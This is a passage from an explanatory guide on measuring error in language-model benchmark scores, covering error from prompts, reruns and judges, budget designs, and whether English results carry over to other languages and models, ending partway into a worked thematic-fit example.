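- *Item-by-prompt.* A prompt can help on some items and hurt on others, like the two templates that each got a different one of the fork and napkin items right.
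- *Reruns.* The model can answer the same item differently under the same prompt.

The amount of variation from each source is a variance component, $\sigma^2$. If the items and prompts are random samples of the kinds the evaluator wants to describe, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item-by-prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NVR}$$

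and the standard error is its square root.

In an invented example, a model gets 80% of answers right, and its variance components are 0.12 for items, 0.0004 for prompts, 0.03 for item-by-prompt and 0.0096 for reruns. They add up to 0.16, the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark at 80% accuracy (0.8 × 0.2). Although the prompt component is only 0.0004, its square root is 0.02, so the model's average differs between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table shows what each source contributes, in squared percentage points, with one run per combination of item and prompt.

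| Source | 100 items, 1 prompt | 100 items, 10 prompts | 10,000 items, 1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.12 |
| Prompts | 4.00 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Item-by-prompt | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Reruns | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total variance | 19.96 | 12.80 | 4.16 |
| Standard error in points | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Adding test items does not remove the error from using a single prompt. Increasing the test set from 100 items to 10,000 still leaves a standard error of 2.0 points, and a million items would not lower it further. With only 100 items, the standard error stays above 3.4 points however many prompts the evaluator tries.

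The usual formula for the standard error, which ignores prompts, gives 4.0 points for 100 items and 0.4 for 10,000. The first figure is slightly too small, and the second is too small by a factor of five. If the errors follow a bell curve, the usual 95% interval would contain the model's average over prompts about 92% of the time with 100 items, 70% with 1,000 and 30% with 10,000. A large benchmark run with one prompt can therefore produce a very narrow interval that misses this average.

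To compare two models, the evaluator subtracts one model's mark from the other's for every combination of item and prompt, then applies the formula to the differences. If a prompt raises both models' scores by 3 points, its effect cancels out. The remaining prompt error comes from prompts that change the two models' scores by different amounts.

### Estimating the components with a pilot

The components differ between tasks, so an evaluator has to measure them. Messing adapts a procedure from generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to separate the errors due to tasks, raters and occasions. The evaluator first runs a pilot, for example 30 items under three prompts with five runs each, which takes 450 calls. Standard statistical software then estimates the components from the marks. The evaluator puts these estimates into the formula, calculates the error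 for several designs and picks one for the full test. The evaluator also uses the estimates from the pilot to calculate the interval around the final score.

The prompt component is the hardest to estimate. The averages for different prompts vary partly because of item-by-prompt effects and reruns, so the software has to subtract that part. If $s^2$ is the variance between the prompts' averages, the estimate is

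$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} = s^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{item-by-prompt}}}{N} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NR}$$

In the example above, an evaluator running a pilot of 450 calls would have to subtract about 0.0011 to find a component of 0.0004. The estimate could easily come out at zero or at several times the true value. More items would reduce this problem, but three prompts would still be a small sample. Even if the evaluator measured each prompt's true average exactly, the variance between three of them could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 370% of the true component. With ten prompts, the range would be about 30% to 210%. A small pilot can therefore reveal a large prompt effect but can't rule out a modest one.

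Messing tested the procedure on a study in which language models rated texts for political ideology. Using a subset of 30 items and three prompts, the procedure correctly identified the largest component for both scoring methods. Its projection of the full study's variance was within 6% for one method and 26% too low for the other. Messing therefore recommends treating projections from small pilots as a guide to what to change, not as exact figures.

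### Where the variation came from in two benchmarks

Messing gave three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) 200 MMLU questions under all five prompts, including the one whose scores differed from the other four. Differences in difficulty between questions made up about half of the variance in single marks. Another 21% came from questions that were hard for some models but not for others, and 20% came from differences between reruns. The three terms involving prompts together made up about 10%, mostly because a prompt helped on some questions and hurt on others.

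On MMLU, Messing's design had roughly half the error of less efficient designs that used the same number of calls. Those designs used one prompt throughout, and one of them ran every question three times. Messing's design used new questions first and added prompts once it had used all 200. After that point, the designs with one prompt stopped improving. Adding prompts can therefore be the best use of extra calls even when prompts are a minor source of variation in single marks, because an evaluator who has run out of items can no longer reduce the item error.

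The result was very different for AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which LLM judges decide whether a model's response is safe. Messing had three judges assess 141 responses from four models under several prompts and temperatures, and disagreement between the judges over particular responses accounted for about 44% of the variance. The judges agreed on most responses, 94% of which were rated safe, but disagreed on borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. The wording of the judges' prompt mattered much less. Using three prompts and three judges took nine times as many calls as the basic design and halved the standard error. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs took 120 times as many calls as the basic design but reduced the error by only another 3%.

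Stronger judges did not solve the problem. In a separate check, disagreement over particular responses made up 24% of the variance with the original three judges and 61% with the stronger three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Messing also simulated an evaluator who ignores the choice of prompt, judge and temperature, and the results matched the formula's prediction for large samples. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the target value 45% of the time with 20 items but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed while the error they left out stayed the same. Messing adjusted the sizes of the three effects to make the pattern clear, so these percentages do not describe a real benchmark.

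On real data, Messing checked whether the ordinary interval from each combination of prompt, judge and temperature contained the average over all combinations. It did so 80% of the time on AILuminate and 49% of the time for the ideology ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. On MMLU, the ordinary intervals contained each model's own average 93% of the time, but they were less than half as wide as the corrected ones, so they are an unreliable guide to the order of closely matched models. The corrected intervals contained the target average 93% of the time in all three cases.

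### Why Brittlebench found larger prompt effects

The MMLU result and the results from Romanou and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies counted different things as prompt variation and neither study's figure is a share of the error in an average score. In Brittlebench, prompt changes accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than about a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU itself, the figure was over half.

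Romanou and colleagues divided up the variance of single marks. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right under prompt $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{within items}}$$

and their prompt share is the second term divided by the total. In the invented example, the second term is 0.0004 + 0.03 + 0.0096 = 0.04, so the prompt share is 0.04/0.16, or 25%. This means that two runs under different prompts would give different marks on about 8% of items (twice 0.04).

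Many of those differences cancel out in the average score. The share of the average's error that comes from prompts also depends on the size of the test. In the three designs in the first table, the two prompt terms make up 35%, 5% and 97% of the variance, although the model and its components are the same. The percentage of error caused by prompts therefore means little without the number of items and prompts.

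Prompt differences that explain little of the variance in single marks can also cause much of the error in an average, because a prompt's effect shifts the whole score and does not shrink as the number of questions grows. In Messing's MMLU data, differences between the prompts' overall scores made up about 2% of the variance in single marks. By the formula above, they would cause roughly 80% of the error in one model's score on 200 questions with a single prompt.

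Messing compared only rephrasings of one instruction, whereas Brittlebench also included typos, padding and added text. Messing had a language model write the rephrasings and treats the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound, because prompts written by different people might vary more.

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their prompt share includes ordinary differences between reruns, which is why they call it an upper bound. Including these differences in the prompt share for Messing's MMLU data would raise it from about 10% to 29%. The Brittlebench figures are useful for judging how often a typo could change an individual answer, but calculating an interval around an average over well-written prompts requires the components in Messing's form.

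The results also depend on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The same outputs gave very different results for the originality of the ideas and the number of ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
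|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Reruns | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Several of the prompts gave the model a creative persona or a method for finding ideas, so the 36.4% does not measure sensitivity to rewording. For the number of ideas, though, reruns contributed eight times as much variance as prompts. An evaluator who ran each prompt once could easily have mistaken a lucky run for a better prompt.

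### How much reruns can help

Running every item several times is a common way to make a score more reliable, but it reduces only the last term of the formula. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the benefit on 99 programming problems with 16 models, two prompts and five runs of each combination. With a single prompt, the item and item-by-prompt components merge into one, $\sigma^2_b$. Unlimited reruns can then reduce the variance by at most a factor of

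$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{\sigma^2_b}$$

The median factor was 1.34, which would narrow a confidence interval by 14%. For the model that varied most between runs, the interval would narrow by 23%. The gains are small because, on average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and reruns would probably help more at higher temperatures or on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

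Zhou and colleagues also show the interval an evaluator would get by treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. It was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about these 99 problems alone. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

The same mistake can make a difference between two models look significant. In the earlier comparison on 100 items, Model A won 9 of the 13 disagreements, so $p$ was 0.27. If the evaluator ran both models ten times, got the same answers each time and counted every run, A would win 90 of 130 and $p$ would fall below 0.0001, although the evaluator would have learned nothing about other items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes this argument in general form and notes that in autumn 2025 one widely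 used index ran the 30 questions of the mathematics test AIME25 ten times each. Averaging those runs is reasonable, but the result is still based on 30 questions.

Reruns can matter more when comparing two models than when scoring one. If the same items are hard for both models, much of the item variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the rerun noise does not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, therefore measures item noise and rerun noise for pairs of models. An evaluator should estimate both from the differences between the models, not just from each model's scores, before deciding that reruns are not worth doing.

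### Error from the choice of judge

A judge enters the formula in the same way as a prompt: if one judge marks every item, more items cannot remove the error from that choice. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out the consequences for comparisons between systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt setup. The harmful component is system-by-judge variation, which arises when a judge favours some systems more than other judges do. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the scores approaches

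$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system-by-judge}}}$$

Reliability here concerns differences between systems, not between items, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. Anand collected 350,000 judgements on at least 42 systems, mostly as scores from 0 to 5. On items from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for chatbots, the limit on reliability with one judge was 0.798 for a panel of six current models. Reaching 0.8 with 30 items took five judges. Adding an old judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate to the panel lowered the limit to 0.600 and raised the number of judges needed to 25, so reliability depends heavily on which judges are included.

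With the larger panel, the smallest difference detectable with one judge was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median gain in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points on the same scale. Most of those gains came from tests that Anand had not measured, and the weak judge made the thresholds higher than they would be for a current panel. The closest comparison is on MT-Bench, where all 17 published gains were smaller than the 0.54 points needed at its usual 80 items. These thresholds apply to claims about judges in general, so a claim only that one named judge prefers a system doesn't need the judge term.

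Changing the judges' task can help more than adding judges. When Anand used MT-Bench's instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 in a matched comparison. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.986, almost eliminating it, though this test had only 11 systems. But in pairwise judging, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. An evaluator can balance this by judging every pair in both orders.

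Averaging over judges doesn't remove errors they share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 language models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other more than with expert raters. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error in matching the ratings to how much the pupils learned. The rest of the error was largely common to all the models, so averaging over more models would give a stable rating that was still wrong.

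### Spending a fixed number of calls

In the formula, the rerun term depends only on the total number of calls, $NVR$. If an evaluator replaces a second run under the same prompt with a run under a new prompt, the rerun term stays the same and both prompt terms shrink. If the evaluator instead replaces it with a run on a new item, both item terms shrink. So when new items and prompts cost nothing, reruns are never the most efficient way to estimate an average over items and prompts.

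Prompts also don't all have to cover every item. The evaluator can give each item one of ten templates at random, so that each template covers about a tenth of the test. With $N$ calls, the variance is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{item-by-prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}$$

The table compares ways of spending 1,000 calls, using the invented components from the start of this section.

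| Design | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 items, each under one of ten prompts | 1.4 |
| 1,000 items, one prompt | 2.4 |
| 250 items, four prompts | 2.5 |
| 250 items, one prompt, four runs | 3.2 |
| 100 items, ten prompts | 3.6 |

The first design takes no more compute than the second and has a much smaller error. When models are compared, each item should have the same template for every model. However, each template's score is based on only 100 items, so the design gives little information about the best or worst prompt.

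A reasonable rule for a fixed number of calls is as follows:

- Run a small pilot with at least three prompts and two or three runs of each, to find any large source of error.
- Spend calls on new items first, running each once and dividing several prompts among them.
- When the items run out, run all of them under more prompts, and stop when the item term makes up most of the remaining error.
- If an LLM judge does the marking, compare two or more judges in the pilot, and use several for the full test if they favour different models.

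For a set of 248 right-or-wrong items with the components above, the standard error is 3.2 points with one prompt, 2.5 with four and 2.3 with ten. Adding more prompts cannot bring it below 2.2, so there is little reason to use more than ten.

The rule changes if items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derived the best number of runs when each item costs $c_p$ to create and each call costs $c_g$:

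$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{\sigma^2_b}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

On their benchmark, five runs per problem would be optimal if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a model call. Semantic items can easily be that expensive. But the formula assumes a single prompt, and an evaluator who has paid for the items will usually gain more by running them under new prompts than by repeating the same one.

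Which error terms to include also depends on what is being estimated. A company that always uses one template should leave out the prompt term and make all its calls with that template. If it also needs only the benchmark accuracy on a fixed list of requests, it can improve the estimate only by rerunning those requests.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are a fair sample of the prompts the claim covers. Ten paraphrases from one language model may be too alike, in which case the real prompt error is larger than the calculated one. The calculations also assume that the items are independent, so a thematic fit set with many nouns per verb has a larger item error than the formula gives. The components should come from the models under test. In Messing's simulations, applying one model's components to another gave projected variances that were wrong by more than half, although the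 recommended change to the design was still right about nine times in ten.

The formula works for averages, but a Spearman correlation with human ratings is not an average of separate marks. To estimate the combined error in a correlation, an evaluator can draw new sets of items and prompts at random from those in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the mean correlation over the prompts. The spread of the results over a few thousand draws gives a rough estimate, though with only a few prompts this estimate tends to understate the error from wording.

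## From English test items to claims about language models in general

The margins in the last two sections cover only the kinds of variation that an evaluator sampled. A test in one language contains no information about how scores differ between languages, so no formula can recover it from the results. Suppose someone wants to know a model's average accuracy over ten languages, all with equal weight, but has tested it only in English. If its English accuracy is $p_E$, the average $\bar{p}$ can be anywhere in the range

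$$\frac{p_E}{10} \;\le\; \bar{p} \;\le\; \frac{p_E + 9}{10}$$

If English accuracy is 80%, the range is 8% to 98%, and adding more English items would not narrow it. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how similar the languages are, and evidence for that assumption.

The same problem arises with abilities the items did not test, models nobody ran, and versions released after the test. A sentence such as "language models understand events" can go beyond the data in all four ways at once, and each generalization needs different evidence.

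### From the items to the ability

A high correlation with Ferretti's ratings shows that a model ranks instruments much as 58 students did. The further claim that this is "event knowledge" depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences.

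| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

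Nearly half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correction for chance).

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the arithmetic test, to show how a claim can go beyond what the test items support. They consider it a generally valid test of solving school mathematics problems. But its creators also describe it as a probe of reasoning, and solving its problems takes reading comprehension and calculation as well as logic, so a model could score higher by improving at any of the three.

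For thematic fit, useful evidence would include results on other roles besides instruments, and agreement with a test in a different format, such as choosing the more plausible of two sentences. But two tests can agree across models just because strong models do well on almost everything. Suppose a thematic fit test and a sentence test correlate at 0.90 across a set of models, and each correlates at 0.93 with the models' average exam score. The correlation that remains after allowing for the exam score is

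$$\frac{0.90 - 0.93 \times 0.93}{1 - 0.93^2} = 0.26$$

Most of the agreement would then reflect general strength, and the two tests would share little that is specific to events. A researcher who wants to claim more should report the remaining correlation as well as the raw one.

### Why English results may not carry over

The linguist Emily Bender has urged researchers since at least 2011 to name the language they study, even when it is English. Damián Blasi and colleagues argued in *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (2022) that researchers had drawn conclusions about the human mind from speakers of one rather unusual language. Both points apply to English semantic benchmarks, whose items and human ratings come from the same language.

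Languages divide up meanings differently, as the Italian words for "skin" showed. German uses *essen* for people eating and *fressen* for animals eating, so the English item "How well does 'dog' fit as the one who eats?" has no single German translation. A dog fits *fressen* very well and *essen* poorly, so the answer depends on which verb the translator chooses.

Languages also mark roles differently. English relies on word order and prepositions, as in "eat with a fork". Finnish adds an ending to the noun, so *haarukka* ("fork") becomes *haarukalla* ("with a fork"). A Finnish template that uses the plain noun omits the usual sign of the role, while one that uses the ending gives the model an extra, imperfect clue, since the same ending can mean "on", as in *pöydällä* ("on the table").

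Some items no longer work when translated. An English test of word senses might include a question about whether "bank" means the same in a sentence about money and a sentence about a river. Spanish would normally use *banco* in one and *orilla* in the other, so the two sentences would no longer share a word to compare. Other items keep their meaning but need a new answer key. For example, raters in Japan would probably score chopsticks higher as an eating instrument than raters in Canada would.

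Translation can make items harder even when the target language is English. *CulturALL* (2026), a set of tasks grounded in local cultures, reports 36.4% accuracy on English translations, about 8 points lower than in the original languages. The paper suggests that translation may have removed some of the cultural context.

### One semantic test in three languages

*SEMBENCH* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of word meaning that needs only a dictionary and an embedding model. The language model reads a definition of one sense of a word, writes an example sentence, and then writes a new definition from that sentence alone. The answer counts as correct if the embedding model rates the new definition as more similar to the original than to the definition of another sense of the word. Guessing would give 50%.

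The team tested 12 open-weight models in English, Spanish and Basque. The table shows seven of them, with their rank among the 12 in brackets.

| Model | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 93.9% (1) | 80.3% (4) | 64.6% (3) |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% (2) | 81.5% (1) | 63.2% (5=) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1% (3) | 78.4% (6) | 65.9% (2) |
| Latxa 70B | 92.7% (4) | 80.9% (2) | 73.6% (1) |
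| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% (5) | 80.8% (3) | 58.5% (9=) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.0% (9) | 72.3% (9) | 63.2% (5=) |
| Latxa 8B | 81.8% (10) | 69.7% (10) | 63.4% (4) |

Across the 12 models, the English ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the Spanish ranking and 0.64 with the Basque one. The clearest example is Latxa 70B, a version of Llama 3.1 70B adapted to Basque. The two models score almost the same in English, but Latxa leads by nearly 8 points in Basque. Someone using the English scores to choose a model for Basque users would miss that difference.

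Much of the remaining reshuffling in Basque could be due to chance. Zubillaga and colleagues describe sets of 1,000 items per language, but every Basque score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 443, so the Basque set was probably smaller. With 443 items, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points, and nine of the 12 models scored between 58% and 66%.

The fall in scores from English to Basque does not measure how much less the models know about Basque. The Basque words had about two senses each and the English words about six, so the wrong definitions may have been easier or harder to rule out in Basque. The embedding model may also be worse at comparing Basque definitions than English ones.

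To check the method, the team compared its rankings with results on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The correlation was 0.93 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.66 in Basque. Most models were close to guessing on the Basque WiC, so there was little real difference between them to rank. The English correlation is also less impressive given that the models ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters and the same embedding model marked both tests. The evidence that the test is valid is therefore strongest in English and weakest in Basque, where a new test would be most useful.

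### Translated tests and locally written ones

Translating an existing benchmark is much cheaper than writing a new one, but some questions depend on cultural knowledge. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had people label which MMLU questions do. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested whether machine-translated MMLU leads to the same conclusions as tests written in the target language. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

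The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the models. For the stricter analysis in the last column, the team predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its reading comprehension score in that language, then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

| Local test | Language | Tau | Did the translated score add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
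| University entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | Yes |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | Yes |
| INCLUDE, a collection of local exams | Lithuanian | 0.87 | Yes |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | Yes |
| Citizenship and residence exams | Danish | 0.82 | Weak evidence |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | Weak evidence |
| Swedish people and events | Swedish | 0.51 | No clear evidence |

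A tau of 0.89 means that two tests rank about 94% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.51 means about 75%. Translated MMLU was therefore a good substitute for Swedish exams in subjects such as medicine, but a poor one for questions about Sweden. Local content may not fully explain the difference, because the Swedish facts test was the only one that required written answers. The high figures are also partly due to the range of model sizes, from under 2 billion parameters to at least 70 billion, because ranking large models above small ones is easier to reproduce than ranking models of similar size.

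These results suggest when a translated thematic fit test might work. People use forks in much the same way in Stockholm and Chicago, so items about common tools could carry over fairly well. Items that depend on local habits or on how the language marks roles need local writers and raters. A researcher could check this by having native speakers write a small set of items and seeing whether it ranks the models the same way as the translated set.

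### The language of the instructions

An evaluator who tests a model in Spanish also has to choose the language of the template around each item. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 short tasks in English, Spanish and Chinese. They varied the language of the instruction, the text and the required answer independently, which gave 27 combinations per task. A reply succeeded only if its meaning, language and format were all correct.

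Averaged over 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate changed by 1.8 points with the language of the instructions, 2.9 with the language of the text, and 11.3 with the language of the answer. The 11.3-point change is partly due to strict marking. A Chinese answer that contained "Room 327" failed because "Room" is English. When the answer was just a time, number or name, Chinese answers did as well as English ones. A semantic test that asks for a number should therefore avoid most of this problem.

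Other studies also find that instruction language has small effects on strong models. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) had models label the emotion in social media posts in five languages. Switching the instructions from Italian to the language of the post changed the results by less than a point for the three best systems that had not been trained on the task, including GPT-6 Luna. The direction of the effect varies between studies. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports that English system prompts did slightly worse than prompts in the language of the question, while *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that English instructions were often better for judging Spanish and Basque text.

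Small models are more sensitive to the choice of prompt language. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that labelling Spanish items with the usual English words "Question" and "Answer" put a model with 1 billion parameters at a disadvantage. Using *Pregunta* and *Respuesta* greatly reduced the gap between its English and Spanish scores. The prompt language can also affect the length of larger models' answers. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen and Tieu, 2026) found that five models' English answers were 37% shorter on average when the prompt was in Norwegian. Under a tight length limit, that could change how many answers are cut off.

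It is less clear whether sensitivity to rewording differs between languages. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) varied the details of ten mathematics problems and found that, for some types of problem, models were as robust in Arabic and Hindi as in languages with more training text. With only 50 items, this is weak evidence. An evaluator can't assume that a spread of 2 points between English templates holds in Basque, and should rerun several templates in each language.

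The largest differences are between ways of measuring. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six model families on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, where one sentence in each pair had an agreement error such as "many details remains". They compared the sentences' probabilities and also asked the models directly which sentence was correct. For the largest chat model in each family, putting a short statement such as "This is a sentence in German", written in the language itself, before each sentence raised average accuracy from 78.3% to 80.6%. The same statement in English raised it to 80.1%, so naming the language, even in English, produced most of the average gain. The gains were mostly in languages with little text on the web, where an English-style test without the statement would underestimate the models.

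### What an English test can settle

It is reasonable to rely on English tests in some cases. For example, a single model that reliably tells suitable instruments from unsuitable ones in English refutes the claim that language models cannot do so. A critic could reply that the model has only learned facts about English words. But much of what thematic fit measures is knowledge about the world, such as the fact that knives cut, and a model can learn this from text in one language and use it in another.

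This argument cannot show that a model has the ability in every language, because using the knowledge also requires understanding the language's words and grammar. In the test by Chen and Jumelet, the largest model in each family, before any chat training, averaged 97.9% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65.3% in the 36 with the least. Guessing gives 50%. The test covers only grammatical agreement, and the smallest languages had the fewest items, but a gap of more than 30 points is too large to ignore.

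Failure in English is stronger evidence about other languages than success is, because models usually do best in English. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), models did better in English than in Chinese on almost 90% of the types of causal problem tested. But the CulturALL result shows that a model can do worse in English when the item belongs to another culture.

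### Adding languages often means small sets again

An evaluator with results from several languages can estimate how much they vary. Suppose Model A leads Model B by 8 points on average over $K$ languages, and the lead has a standard deviation of $s$ between languages. If the languages were a random sample and the error from items were negligible, the 95% margins would be

$$\text{average lead: } \pm\, t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}, \qquad \text{lead in one new language: } \pm\, t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}}$$

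where $t$ is 2.78 for five languages. With $s$ at 5 points, the average lead is between 2 and 14 points, but in a sixth language Model A could be anywhere from 7 points behind to 23 ahead. Benchmark builders also tend to choose languages with plenty of text and available speakers, so the true uncertainty about a neglected language is larger.

Piccolo and colleagues use two labels to separate such claims. A result holds "on our datasets" if the average over their ten datasets is significant, and is "generalisable to new datasets" only if an analysis that treats the datasets as a sample also supports it. The distinction mattered because results varied widely between datasets. On average, their best untrained systems scored about a point below a model trained on the dataset in question, but on single datasets either approach won by up to 22 points.

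Benchmarks for newly covered languages often have small test sets. Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama are the two written standards of Oshiwambo, a group of dialects with more than a million speakers in Namibia and Angola. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a plan for what would be their first published translation benchmark. It will have 600 English sentences, each translated into both languages. The headline score will come from 180 of these, which developers will agree not to look at while building their systems.

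The plan covers 11 difficulties, such as negation and the agreement of verbs with noun classes, with about nine blind items for each. If each item were marked right or wrong and a system got seven of the nine right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 45% to 94%. Küpers therefore plans to publish the scores for each difficulty only as a guide to where systems are weak. He warns that even on all 180 items, differences below about 3 points on the main metric may be noise. All the source sentences are in English, but about 30% are based on questions that people sent to a Namibian chatbot, so they reflect local needs better than a translated exam would.

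### From the models tested to other models

Researchers usually test the models they can afford or download, and many of these are closely related. The 12 models in SemBench include four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, and both Latxa models derive from Llama 3.1. The 12 are therefore not independent examples of language models, and none is a leading commercial system.

Thellmann and colleagues checked whether any one model family was responsible for a result by repeating their analysis 17 times, leaving out a different family each time. The four positive results in the table held every time. The Danish result lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, so the table lists it as weak evidence.

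Findings can vary widely even among models with similar overall ability. Chen and Jumelet measured the share of above-chance grammar accuracy that models lost when their developers trained them for chat. The average loss was 1.4% for the small multilingual model TinyAya and 30.9% for the largest Gemma 4. Studying either model alone would have given a misleading picture of what chat training does.

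To support a claim about current models in general, a study needs to test several model families from different developers, include the strongest available models, and find a result that does not depend on any single family. No sample can represent all possible models, since most of them do not exist yet.

### From retired versions to current ones

Developers may withdraw a model before a study that tested it appears. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested 28 models and noted that OpenAI had already withdrawn some of the GPT-3 versions. Nobody can rerun the tests on those versions to check a surprising result or try a better prompt.

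How long a finding holds depends on the kind of claim. A demonstration that some model could do a task remains true of that model, and newer models can usually do the task too. Claims that models cannot do something become outdated much faster. Findings about methods, such as the need to try several prompts, may still hold after the original figures are out of date, but researchers still have to check how large the effect is now.

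A model's scores may not predict even its successor's. Chen and Jumelet tested the largest chat models in two generations of Google's Gemma family. When they used probabilities, Gemma 3 scored 79.5% and the newer Gemma 4 scored 76.1%. When they asked the models directly, Gemma 3 scored 74.0% and Gemma 4 scored 82.3%. Whether the family had improved at grammar depended on the method, so an evaluator could not have predicted the new scores by adding a few points to the old ones.

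The best evidence about a current model version comes from a rerun with the same items, prompts and scoring code. Küpers plans to run Claude Opus 5 on the 600 Oshiwambo items before their release, but the trial results from Claude Opus 4.7 came from an earlier set of 423 items, so a difference between the two results could come from the items as well as from the model. Rerunning a small semantic benchmark takes little work compared with collecting the human ratings. If a rerun is impossible, the author should date the result and report it in the past tense.

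### Three claims rewritten

If the evidence is one model's correlation with the Ferretti ratings, a paper could report: "On 248 English pairs of verbs and instruments, Model A's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average ratings of 58 students. The 95% interval, which reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items, was 0.51 to 0.68." That result is not enough to support the broader claim that "language models understand what tools are for."

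SemBench gives some support to the claim "Qwen3 32B is the best open model for word meaning", but only in English and only among the models tested. The claim could be rewritten as "Of 12 open-weight models, Qwen3 32B had the highest SemBench score in English, at 93.9%, with three others within 1.2 points. In Basque, Latxa 70B led with 73.6%."

Dentella and colleagues found that, in 2023, two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT correctly answered 57.2% of direct questions about whether 80 English sentences were grammatical. This result is specific to the language, models, date and method, so it does not show that language models in general cannot recognise grammatical sentences. It is also consistent with the later finding that GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants.

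## A worked example: eight prompts and four small datasets of thematic fit

Readers can apply all of these checks to the study that supplied the fork item. Alshemali and colleagues asked whether language models have knowledge of thematic fit that prompting can bring out. They posted the study in October 2024 and a revised version in 2026. Both versions tested GPT-4 Turbo under eight prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current models, so the study is now useful mainly as an example of method.

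### Four datasets and eight prompts

| Set | Items | Roles | People who gave ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 1,444 | agent (who acts), patient (who or what is acted on) | 120 students |
| Padó | 414 | the same two, plus a third role | 100 volunteers |
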